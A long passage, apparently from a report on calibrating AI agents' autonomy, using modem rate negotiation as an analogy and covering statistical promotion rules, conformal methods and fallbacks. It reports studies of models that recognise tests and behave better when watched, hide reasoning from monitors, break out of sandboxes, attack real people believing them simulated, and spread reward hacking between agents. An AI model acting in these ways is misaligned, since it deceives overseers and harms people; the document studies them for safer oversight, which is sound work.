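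Asking the model whether it will succeed is even quicker. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut had models predict whether they would succeed at a task and compared the predictions with the results. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. On tasks with many steps, several models became more overconfident as they worked.

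Kaddour and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), where they asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after their work. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. The estimates were most accurate when the agents were told to look for bugs.

A model's predictions of its own success can be useful even when they are too high. Suppose it predicts 90% success on tasks that it completes 60% of the time, and 80% on tasks that it completes 30% of the time. The predictions rank the tasks correctly, so reviewers could start with those that have the lowest predicted success rates. But an operator that set the autonomy level from those predictions would expect failure rates of 10% and 20%, and get 40% and 70%. V.34 avoided this problem by having the receiving modem measure the line.

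### When a model recognises the test

The main objection to treating a test of an AI system like a modem's line probe is that the system can recognize the test. A telephone line carries a test tone just as it carries any other signal of the same strength and frequency, but an AI model can infer that it is in a test from clues such as every customer having an invented name or the database containing only a dozen records. If it then behaves better than it would in deployment, good test results are poor evidence for giving it more autonomy.

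AISI has evidence that current models often suspect they are being tested. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developer intends. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

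The 96% is the share of cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not it was convinced or acted differently as a result. To interpret this figure, an operator would also need to know how often the model suspects a test during real work. If it did so 90% of the time, suspicion would be almost as common in real work as in the test, and its behaviour in the test might be a fair guide. If it did so 5% of the time, the test would mostly show how the model behaves when it suspects a test, which it would seldom do in real work.

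The figure may also be lower for ordinary office tasks, such as processing invoices, because they look less suspicious than alignment evaluations, which often give a model an opportunity to misbehave. In earlier tests of Claude models, for example, AISI simulated work inside an AI company to see whether a model would sabotage safety research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The share was much higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy, where an operator most needs a reliable result.

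Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.2 is consistent with AISI's. According to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company reported that the model more often voiced suspicion that it was in a test than other recent Claude models did, and that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside files or passwords in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

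That improvement could come from better training or from the models being better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October about which explained newer models' better behaviour.

Anthropic also had an investigator examine each transcript of its automated behavioural tests with interpretability tools, which extract some of what a model is representing as it works. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This measure is more useful to an operator than the 96%, because it concerns what the model did. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave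 almost no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the result tentative. If it held elsewhere, an operator whose test looked like a benchmark could underestimate cheating by a factor of about five.

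In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspected one in 96% of 300 tasks, only the other 12 would provide evidence about its normal conduct. If it behaved well in all 12, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that its normal misbehavior rate is below about 22%. They would need about 300 such tasks to show that the rate is below 1%.

That calculation is too pessimistic for many kinds of failure. A model that can't read a smudged invoice still won't be able to read it if it notices it is being tested, although it may check its answer more carefully. Recognising the test mainly affects what the model chooses to do, such as whether it takes a forbidden shortcut or reports its own mistake. An operator can therefore trust tests of the model's abilities more than tests of how it chooses to behave.

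### What operators can do about it

Testing on real traffic removes the most obvious clues that the model is being tested. In shadow operation, the customers, records and deadlines are all real, so there are no invented cases to detect. The model may still detect the test because nobody carries out its proposals or because its tools never change anything. Real traffic also contains few of the dangerous cases that the operator most wants to test, and adding invented ones brings back the risk that the model will detect them.

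More realistic test environments also help. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a news summary, advises software developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. A company can copy its real records, which most benchmark designers can't do. Containment makes realism harder, since an agent that finds every outside address blocked has a clue that it is being tested. Blocked addresses are not a clue if the agent will have no outside access in real use either. Newer models also notice more, so an imitation that works this year may fail next year.

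Reading a model's reasoning can miss its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of tests and did not always put it into words. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. Such a model could also infer, without writing it down, that it is being tested. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

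An operator can measure the effect directly by copying peralice's method, which is to run the same tasks with and without a line that mentions a test and compare the failure rates. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 34% to 7%, the operator needs about 35 runs of each version, while a fall from 1% to 0.2% requires about 1,500 of each. The comparison is therefore practical for large effects and for tasks on which the agent often fails. If the model already suspects a test in both versions, the extra line will change nothing and the result will be falsely reassuring.

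Another approach is to keep testing after release. If the same logging and random checks continue, a model that behaves well in tests because it suspects it is being checked will have the same reason to behave well after release. This depends on the operator keeping up the checks and on the model being unable to tell which actions they miss. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that control should rest mainly on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, and less on tests before release.

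Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real work as a test. AISI's researchers rebuilt the July exercise as a simulation to study why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models.

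Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. A model that excuses an attack during a test because it thinks the situation is simulated might use the same excuse in deployment. Bad conduct in a test should therefore lower the starting level of autonomy, while good conduct is weaker grounds for raising it. Modems did not need such a rule because good and bad readings were equally trustworthy.

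### Setting the starting level with a margin

The operator should base the starting level on the upper bound of the failure rate rather than the average. For example, of the software-repair agent's four levels, level 3 lets documentation changes go live after automatic checks, and level 4 extends this to all permitted changes. Suppose the company will accept serious errors in 1% of documentation changes and 0.1% of code changes. In testing, the agent completes 400 documentation tasks without a serious error, which gives an upper bound of 0.75%, and makes two serious errors in 900 code tasks, for a bound of about 0.7%. The agent would start at level 3, because its bound for documentation is within the limit and its bound for code is far above it.

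The company then has to allow for errors the reviewers missed. If they found 80% of the errors planted in documentation, the bound rises to about 0.93%, still just below 1%. If they found 70%, it rises to 1.07% and the agent should start at level 2. The agent should also start at level 2 if adding a line about a test changed its behavior, because none of the bounds would then be reliable.

A modem gave up little speed by keeping a safety margin, since its next rate down was only 2,400 bit/s slower. The steps between autonomy levels are larger. At level 2 a person reviews every change, and reviewing 50 changes a day at five minutes each takes more than four hours. An operator who expects only small errors and has a good way to reverse them may reasonably decide that this is too much and start at level 3. The operator can also create a smaller step, for example by letting changes go live only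 in internal documentation.

The operator should record the model version, tools, permissions and types of task it tested, whatever level of autonomy it chooses, because the result applies only to that combination. If the developer replaces the model, the operator has to test again, as a modem did when it dialled a new number.

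## Raising and lowering autonomy from observed errors

After two modems agreed on a rate, they kept monitoring for errors and changed the rate when the evidence was strong enough. An operator can adjust an AI system's autonomy in the same way, but only if the operator can detect the system's mistakes. V.42's checksums exposed nearly every damaged frame within moments. Most AI work has no comparable check, because a letter to a customer can be well written and still give bad advice.

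### Substitutes for a checksum

Operators have five main substitutes. The table lists them from fastest to slowest.

| Signal | Typical delay | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Seconds | Faults that nobody wrote a test for |
| A second model's judgement | Seconds | Mistakes that both models make |
| User corrections | Minutes to days | Errors that users overlook or quietly fix |
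| Sampled human review | Days | Rare errors, and ones that reviewers overlook |
| Delayed outcomes, such as audits and complaints | Weeks or months | Harm that nobody traces to the agent |

The order is almost reversed when the signals are ranked by how much a good result proves. A passed test shows only that the work satisfies the test, while a clean audit three months later is good evidence that an invoice was right. An operator can lower autonomy on a fast, imperfect signal, because that decision has to be quick and a false alarm leads only to some extra reviewing. The operator can wait for slower evidence before raising autonomy.

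A company that counted every user interruption as an error would overstate the agent's failure rate, so it needs to sort interruptions by cause first. Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5%, the user had changed the requirements.

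A second model can check every action. In the trial with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automated check stopped 937 of the dangerous commands and the testers stopped 143. The automated check missed only 6 of those 143, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. Because two signals may miss the same errors, an operator that combines them has to measure what they catch together.

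A second model that checks an agent's work will also flag some correct work. Suppose the agent gets 1% of tasks wrong, and the checking model flags 89% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones. It will flag about 2.9% of all tasks, and fewer than a third of those will contain an error. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports that its automated review interrupts users in about 7% of chats, but that figure doesn't measure how often the review is right.

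Whichever signal the operator uses, it has to allow for the errors that the signal misses:

true failure rate ≈ observed failure rate ÷ share of failures caught

If reviewers catch only 30% of failures, an observed rate of 1% means a true rate of about 3.3%. The operator can estimate the share that reviewers catch by planting known errors, as it did before deployment, and should keep planting them during deployment. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If a company's reviewers tired in the same way, its observed error rate would fall by about 70% even if the agent had not improved.

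*Safe-SDL* proposes a filter that checks each command an AI system gives to laboratory equipment. If a command would take the equipment outside its safe region, the filter substitutes the nearest command that would not. The size of these corrections could serve as a graded signal, like the scatter that helped a Codex modem judge whether a line was clean. By recording it, a laboratory could learn from near misses long before it had enough accidents to count.

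### A sequential test for changing the level

The operator also needs a rule for how many errors justify a change in autonomy. The statistician Abraham Wald published a suitable method in 1945. The operator keeps a running score of how much better one failure rate fits the results than another, and stops once the difference is large enough.

Suppose a failure rate of 1% is acceptable and 5% is not. The operator accepts a 5% chance of lowering an agent that fails 1% of the time, and a 5% chance of raising one that fails 5% of the time. The score starts at zero and changes after each task:

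- A failure adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.609.
- A success subtracts ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.041.
- The limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05) = ±2.944.

The operator lowers the autonomy level if the score rises to 2.944 and raises the level if the score falls to −2.944. The score returns to zero after either change.

From a score of zero, two failures trigger a fallback if no more than six successes come before the second one. Raising autonomy takes 72 successes in a row, or 111 successes if there is one failure among them. This difference arises even though the operator set equal chances of wrongly raising and wrongly lowering autonomy. A failure is five times as likely from the bad agent as from the good one, while a success is only about 4% more likely from the good agent, so it takes about 39 successes to cancel one failure. The Codex modem also required far more evidence to speed up than to slow down, but its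 designers built in that difference.

The table shows how the test would treat agents with different failure rates if their errors were independent and the operator saw all of them.

| True failure rate | Chance of a rise | Chance of a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 3% |
| 1.5% | 89% | 11% |
| 2.5% | 54% | 46% |
| 5% | 5% | 95% |

The test needs about 110 tasks on average for an agent that fails 1% of the time and about 80 for one that fails 5% of the time. At 50 tasks a day, most decisions would come within a few days.

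A rise does not prove that the agent's failure rate is 1%. By the zero-failure bound, 72 clean tasks show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 4.1%. The test compares 1% with 5%, and an agent that fails 2.5% of the time is slightly more likely to rise than to fall. An operator that could not accept 2.5% would have to compare closer rates, which takes more tasks.

Missed errors do more damage. If reviewers catch 30% of failures, an agent that fails 5% of the time appears to fail 1.5% of the time, and its chance of being given more autonomy increases from 5% to 89%. The operator can correct for this by comparing the failure rates reviewers would see, 0.3% and 1.5%, instead of the true rates of 1% and 5%. The agent then needs 244 tasks with no observed failures, instead of 72, to gain more autonomy.

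Repeating a test for raising an agent's autonomy makes the test weaker. If an agent that makes errors on 5% of its tasks has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The operator should limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence at each one.

The score gives every failure the same weight, so a misspelt name counts as much as a deleted customer file. Serious errors need a separate score with lower tolerances. To distinguish a serious-error rate of 0.01% from one of 0.05%, the operator would need about 7,360 tasks without a serious error before raising autonomy. For errors that rare, a limit on autonomy fixed in advance will often be more practical.

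### Expanding from a setting known to be safe

The sequential test helps an operator decide when to change a setting, but not how far to change it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm that deals with the size of the step. It searches for a system's best setting while trying to avoid any setting whose result would fall below a safety threshold.

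SafeOpt starts with at least one setting that people already know to be safe. It also needs a number *L* that limits how quickly the result can change from one setting to another. If *f*(*x*) is the true result at setting *x*, this smoothness assumption is

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *L* × distance between *x* and *x*′

The algorithm tests a safe setting, calculates a cautious lower estimate of its result, and adds a neighbouring setting to the safe set if

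lower estimate − *L* × distance ≥ safety threshold

Suppose an agent may approve refunds of up to £20 on its own, and the company wants at least 95% of its refund decisions to be right. The company is sure that each extra pound on the limit lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the results at £20 support an accuracy of at least 97%, the limit can rise to £40. If the results at £40 support only 96%, the limit can rise only to £50 until there is more evidence.

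SafeOpt gets its estimates from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses the tested settings to predict the result at every other setting, with a range of uncertainty. It then tests the safe setting with the most uncertain prediction, considering only those that might be the best or might expand the safe set. Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability chosen in advance, SafeOpt tries only safe settings and eventually finds one close to the best it can reach. It can't reach safe settings that lie beyond unsafe ones, so if a limit of £60 were unsafe and a limit of £100 were safe, it would not find the £100 limit.

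Researchers tested SafeOpt on measurements from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, where a bad choice of electrodes can be painful. An ordinary search algorithm soon chose settings below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt did so very rarely.

The proof also needs a bound on a second measure of how irregular the unknown function is. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn et al., 2024) argues that in practice people can seldom derive this bound from what they know. As far as Fiedler and colleagues could tell, every existing implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used a rule of thumb instead, which voided the safety guarantee. They designed a version that doesn't need this bound but still requires a known *L*.

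Even that requirement is hard to meet for AI autonomy. Refund limits, actions per day and time between reviews are numerical settings, so neighbouring values may well have similar effects. But two permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and the operator cannot detect that jump in risk from measurements taken before combining them. Risk can also jump as a refund limit rises, for example if fraudsters start to target the agent once it can approve more than £100. SafeOpt is therefore most useful within an autonomy level, for settings whose effects the operator already understands.

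### Controlling the long-run error rate

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposes a method that needs no smoothness assumption. It builds on conformal prediction, which replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen frequency. For a frequency of 90%, conformal prediction measures how badly the right answer fitted the model's prediction in past cases, and finds the level of misfit that 90% of those cases did not exceed. In a new case, the set includes every answer whose misfit is within that level.

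An operator could use the size of the set to control autonomy. Suppose an agent assigns invoices to accounts. If the set contains one account, the agent posts the invoice alone, and otherwise it asks a clerk. Ordinary conformal prediction works only if new invoices resemble the old ones statistically. Adaptive conformal inference instead changes the error setting after every case:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

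Here α is the target error rate, α(t) is the current setting, and err(t) is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the setting moves. With a target of 10% and Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. A lower setting produces larger sets, so the agent asks the clerk more often. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the errors settle at one in ten.

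The proof is short. Adding up all the changes shows that the total movement in α(t) equals γ times the gap between the expected and actual number of errors. The setting can't move far, because below 0 the set contains every possible answer and can't miss, and above 1 it is empty and must miss. The gap therefore stays limited, and after *T* cases

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γ*T*)

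If the setting starts at 10%, the right-hand side is 181/*T*. After 10,000 cases the average error must lie between about 8.2% and 11.8%, however the invoices changed. After 1,000 cases it could still be as high as 28%. In tests on share prices, Gibbs and Candès's method stayed close to its 90% target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed setting failed badly on shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

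The guarantee covers only the long-run average. An agent could be right about 900 small invoices and wrong about the 100 largest, and still meet a 10% target. The average also includes the cases sent to the clerk. If the agent posts half the invoices alone and all the misses fall in that half, 20% of its unsupervised postings are wrong.

The method also loosens the setting when there are few errors, so an agent that does better than its target will gain autonomy until it makes mistakes 10% of the time. A modem benefited from this because its errors did little harm, but for many AI tasks an operator would prefer to keep the lower error rate.

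Gibbs and Candès learned each share's true volatility soon after predicting it. To use their method, the invoice agent's operator would need to know the right account for every invoice, including those that no clerk saw, so the method still depends on a good error signal.

*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that a small step size makes the setting adapt slowly, while a large one can make it oscillate.

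### Applications to language models and agents

Several recent systems apply these ideas to language models. *CAS* (2026) uses adaptive conformal inference in a search agent whose behaviour changes as it learns. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies it to scores for AI agents. After one new release, the ranges around the scores widened by 35% within six hours and narrowed over 48 hours, while fixed ranges became less reliable. *CORA* (2026) uses a related method for an agent that operates a mobile phone. The user sets an "autonomy budget", and the system aims to keep the rate of harmful actions within it.

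A budget for average error can hide the errors that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives the example of an agent paying an invoice, where a malicious web page might change the recipient. If the system averages errors over every field in the payment, the average can stay within budget even when there are too many errors in the recipient field. The paper proposes a separate budget for each type of field.

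Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a hospital whose contract is breached if an automatic checker rejects more than 5% of the answers its AI assistant releases. A cluster of early failures would breach the contract even if later answers brought the average down. Their method therefore aims to control the error rate among released answers at every moment, not only in the long run.

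It does so with a score that the hospital multiplies after each answer. In a simplified version with one confidence threshold, each answer above the threshold multiplies the score by 1.025 if it passes the check and by 0.525 if it fails. The score starts at 1, and the hospital starts releasing such answers when it reaches 20, which takes 122 passes if none fail. If the chance of failure is always at least 5%, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. This holds however often the hospital looks at the score, even if the answers are not independent.

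The full method tests 15 confidence thresholds at once and uses the most permissive one that passes. Of the ten methods Khosravi and Huo compared, only this one kept to its error guarantee in every test without refusing to release answers. Its formal bound still allows the error rate to exceed 5%, by a margin that shrinks as the hospital releases more answers. The guarantee also covers only the checker's verdict, so a harmful answer that passes the check counts as a success.

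### When the tasks or the model change

A good record is evidence of how an agent performs in the conditions where it earned that record. Hodge and colleagues describe one way those conditions can change, called covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. An example is a vision system trained on daytime pictures that then has to work at night. The causes they give include simple faults, such as one program sending a temperature in Fahrenheit to another that expects Celsius. For an office agent, the equivalent might be a new supplier whose invoices put the tax in a different place.

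Errors can also become rarer after a change, which wastes capacity. *Green SARC* (2026) describes a system that controls what AI agents may spend. The system set a threshold to cover 90% of cases using short conversations, but the threshold covered 98.8% of cases in long ones, so the system rejected work it could have accepted. Adaptive conformal inference brought coverage back to 90.0%.

Updates to the model are harder to notice. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models under different settings for numerical precision and randomness. Changing these settings shifted the models' scores on the same tasks enough to make reliability estimates much too optimistic. An AI supplier could make such a change to save money without changing the model's name. The operator should ask its supplier to report these changes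 and restart the sequential test after each one.

The sequential test fails if errors come in bursts, even when the tasks and model stay the same. Suppose an agent handles 50 tasks a day and fails all of them on one random day in 20, perhaps because a data feed breaks. Its overall failure rate is 5%. If its errors were independent, it would have a 2.5% chance of completing its first 72 tasks without a failure. With these bursts, the chance is 90%, because it only needs two good days. An operator should therefore require a minimum period as well as a minimum number of tasks.

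### Errors that spread between agents

Agents that work together can also copy each other's errors. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade special code to satisfy a test and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

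When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Lowering the first agent's autonomy would not have helped the later agents, because they could still copy its code. Vaid did not test whether deleting the code would stop the spread.

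The habit could carry over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it had not. Starting a new conversation for each task may remove much of the effect.

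Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The planted agent did not cause all of this, because it had only six neighbours and 11% is about 21 agents per network. A separate experiment showed that seeing honest colleagues fail the test could also lead agents to cheat.

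The results varied greatly between models and problems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often cheating would start in an ordinary company.

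Vaid's results are still a serious warning about using automatic tests as an error signal. In the experiments, honest agents failed the visible test and cheating agents passed it. An operator that fed those results into the sequential test would have given the honest agents less autonomy and the cheating agents more. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

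Results from agents that share a record are no more independent than results from nearly identical test tasks. If 72 agents copy one solution, the operator should count their clean results as one result until someone has reviewed the solution. When a failure appears, the operator should look for the same fault in the work of every agent that could have seen it.

Warnings helped if they came early. In the networks, messages from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so if the cheat was already recorded as accepted. An operator that finds a fault should therefore tell the other agents before the work passes its automatic tests.

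### Promotion rules

Proposed rules for raising autonomy usually combine measured results with a person's decision. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent with a separate autonomy level for each skill, so an agent that writes reports well would not be allowed to send them on that basis. For each skill, the agent first observes, then produces drafts that a person reviews in full, then proposes outputs for approval, and finally works alone under monitoring.

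After the observation stage, each promotion has up to four conditions:

1. People corrected a smaller share of the latest batch of work than of the batch three earlier.
2. That share is below a fixed threshold.
3. If there is a tested automatic scorer, enough of the work meets its standard.
4. A person has authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

Demotion is automatic when corrections become too frequent or the work becomes too unfamiliar. As with the Codex modems, only a rise needs consent.

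The first condition requires an agent to improve, so one that needed no corrections in either batch would stay at its level forever. A low, steady correction rate should be enough to meet it. Weber and Taneja's small trial measured output quality and did not test the promotion rule, so there is no evidence yet of how often the rule would promote the wrong agent.

They do recognise the more important problem that a low correction rate may mean either that the agent makes few errors or that the reviewer misses them. They recommend seeded checks to find out which. The person who authorises a promotion should also see the results of these checks. Otherwise the authorisation adds little, because it relies on the same correction rate as the automatic conditions.

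*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) also proposes planning for what happens after promotion. It would expand autonomy only if each safety property has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance, and a named person who takes over when there is trouble. For recoverability, the signal might be the time it takes to undo a test change. This design proposal has no trial results, but it would prevent a common problem, in which a company monitors an agent without having decided what to do when the measurements get worse.

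A rule can also be much simpler. Claude Code's automatic mode returns to manual approvals after its check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. This count is easy to understand, but a session with 2,000 actions is far more likely to reach 20 blocks than one with 50. A rate or a sequential score would treat long and short sessions more evenly.

### Whether users' trust follows reliability

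Most users have no formal rule for when to give an AI more autonomy, but Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude Code run without manual approval about twice as often as beginners. The same study found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

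The best evidence that trust follows reliability comes from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the model judged which tasks had succeeded, and the users worked for Anthropic, which develops it.

Other findings fit less well. The longest stretches of autonomous work grew smoothly, without jumping when better models came out. Anthropic cites this pattern as part of its case that models can handle more autonomy than they get, but the same pattern would appear if users were just getting used to the tool. People also don't supervise difficult work more closely. On Anthropic's public service, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes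 impractical in long tasks. This is plausible, but it would mean that autonomy depends on convenience as well as reliability.

According to Anthropic, users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans it presented, so they evidently do examine some of its work. Yet a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks. Some of those users may have had good reason to trust the agent, and others may just have been tired of the prompts.

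The comparison between beginners and experienced users also has a selection problem. People whose agent kept breaking things may have quit before their 750th session, leaving the experienced group with more people whose agent worked well. Claude Code also required manual approval by default during the study, so some of the change may reflect users learning where to change this setting.

An operator could measure how closely its users' trust matches the agent's reliability by comparing how much autonomy each team grants with how often that team later reverses the agent's changes. Anthropic has not published this comparison.

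## Falling back when reliability drops

An AI system may be in the middle of a task when its operator decides to lower its autonomy. To fall back, it needs a lower level of autonomy that the operator already knows is safe, enough time to reach that level, and a way to get there from the unfinished task.

A modem can move to a slower rate, which is at least as reliable, and the sender can repeat any frames lost during the change. If no rate works, the modem ends the call with a procedure called a cleardown.

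An AI agent may have no safe place to stop. Suppose an agent is moving 2 million customer records to a new database, deleting each old record after copying it. Halfway through, it starts to garble addresses. If the operator stops it, the company's website, which still reads from the old database, can't find half the customers. If the agent carries on, it damages more records. Going back means copying a million records to the old database, using either the faulty agent or an untested program.

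The task could be designed to avoid this problem. If the agent only copies records, and the website uses the old database until someone has checked the new one, the operator can stop the agent at any moment without harm. Database engineers also group changes into transactions, which take effect either completely or not at all. Emails and payments can't be part of a transaction because their effects lie outside the database. An operator should therefore list a task's safe stopping points before the agent starts, and keep a person in charge of any part of the task that has none.

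### The timing condition

A fallback prevents irreversible harm only if

detection time + switching time < time to irreversible harm

Detection time runs from the first bad action until a person or program recognises the problem. Switching time runs from then until the agent can do no more damage.

Suppose an agent takes one action every 5 seconds and a review takes 10 minutes to reveal a problem. The agent will take 120 actions before anyone can respond. Anthropic's sample of tool calls put the irreversible share at 0.8%. If this agent's actions have the same mix and are independent, the chance that at least one of the 120 is irreversible is

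1 − (1 − 0.008)^120 ≈ 62%

To keep that chance below 5%, the operator would have to stop the agent within six actions, or 30 seconds. This is a rough guide, because many irreversible actions do no harm and an agent that has become unreliable may take a different mix of actions.

Delays of this length are plausible in practice. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applied hazard-analysis methods from older industries to a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. The paper questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with the agent. At one action every 5 seconds, the agent could take 360 actions in that time.

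They also describe how a stop command can come too late even when every component works. A warning may wait in a queue, or the person who receives it may have to follow a slow decision procedure. In the published safety frameworks, they found a named authority that could expand a model's deployment but none that could reduce it. Companies may have settled this internally without publishing it. If they haven't, working out who may give the order adds to the switching time.

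An operator can meet the timing condition by detecting problems sooner, slowing the agent down or delaying the harm. An agent limited to one action every two minutes can take only five actions during a 10-minute review delay, but it loses most of its speed. Holding only the irreversible actions usually makes more sense. If the company's software holds each payment for 15 minutes, a 10-minute review is fast enough as long as switching takes less than five minutes.

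Checking an action before it runs is better still. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that the company built after its models broke into real systems during tests. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The agent then can't do more damage while waiting for the person to respond, but any action the classifier misses still runs.

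The table compares five kinds of fallback.

| Fallback | Trigger | Typical delay | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple controller takes over | The system nears a state from which the controller could not recover | Milliseconds to seconds | The monitor misjudges the state, or both controllers share a fault |
| Minimal risk condition | A fault, or conditions outside the system's design | Seconds to minutes | The stopping place or the manoeuvre is itself dangerous |
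| Reduced permissions | Too many errors, or an attempt at a forbidden action | Seconds, or until old credentials expire | The agent finds another way in |
| A more predictable model | A monitor flags a request or a run of errors | Seconds | The monitor misses the problem, or the second model does the task badly |
| Referral to a person | The system asks for help, or an alarm sounds | Seconds in a car, minutes to days in an office | The person is absent, distracted or too trusting |

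### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001, lets an unproven controller run a machine under the supervision of a simpler, verified one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller with no safety guarantee normally runs the machine. The backup is a safe controller that may do little more than halt the machine. A monitor switches between the two using a rule that engineers have to design for each use.

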